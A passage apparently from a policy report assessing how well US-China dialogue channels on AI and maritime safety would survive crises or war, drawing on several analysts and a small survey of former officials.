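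Nobody else appears to have published a ranking of these channels, but several writers have said what makes a channel last. The maritime safety talks met all three of Godek and Elmgren's conditions (regular meetings, a narrow subject and value for both sides), but China still cancelled the talks in August 2022. They resumed 20 months later, so the conditions may better explain why a channel comes back than whether it keeps working in a crisis.

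Elmgren and Koh's case for civilian hosts agrees with the ranking for crises. They don't claim that their case would hold in a war, and the ranking doesn't support it there.

Brookings attributes its own dialogue's survival to mutual interest. In this ranking, the dialogue would survive a crisis but last only days once fighting starts, because the Tsinghua members would still need approval. That estimate may be too pessimistic for a long war, in which the leaders might come to see the value of private contact and order the approvals.

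Xiao argues that the obstacles to cooperation are now more political than technical. The table is consistent with this, since permission is the first thing to fail in seven of its nine rows.

Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from unofficial AI dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The people from the unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny, Kimmel drew it largely from personal contacts, and the question was about progress in peacetime. Still, the answers suggest that a channel's subject may also affect how long it lasts, which the rule leaves out. If two channels had identical dependencies but one dealt with nuclear weapons and the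 other with chip-making, the nuclear one could last longer because leaders would have more reason to keep approving it.

Critics of the incident channel worry less about how long it would last than about whether anyone would know when to use it. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche cited Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But he argued that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for when an AI incident calls for a warning, or for how to respond to one.
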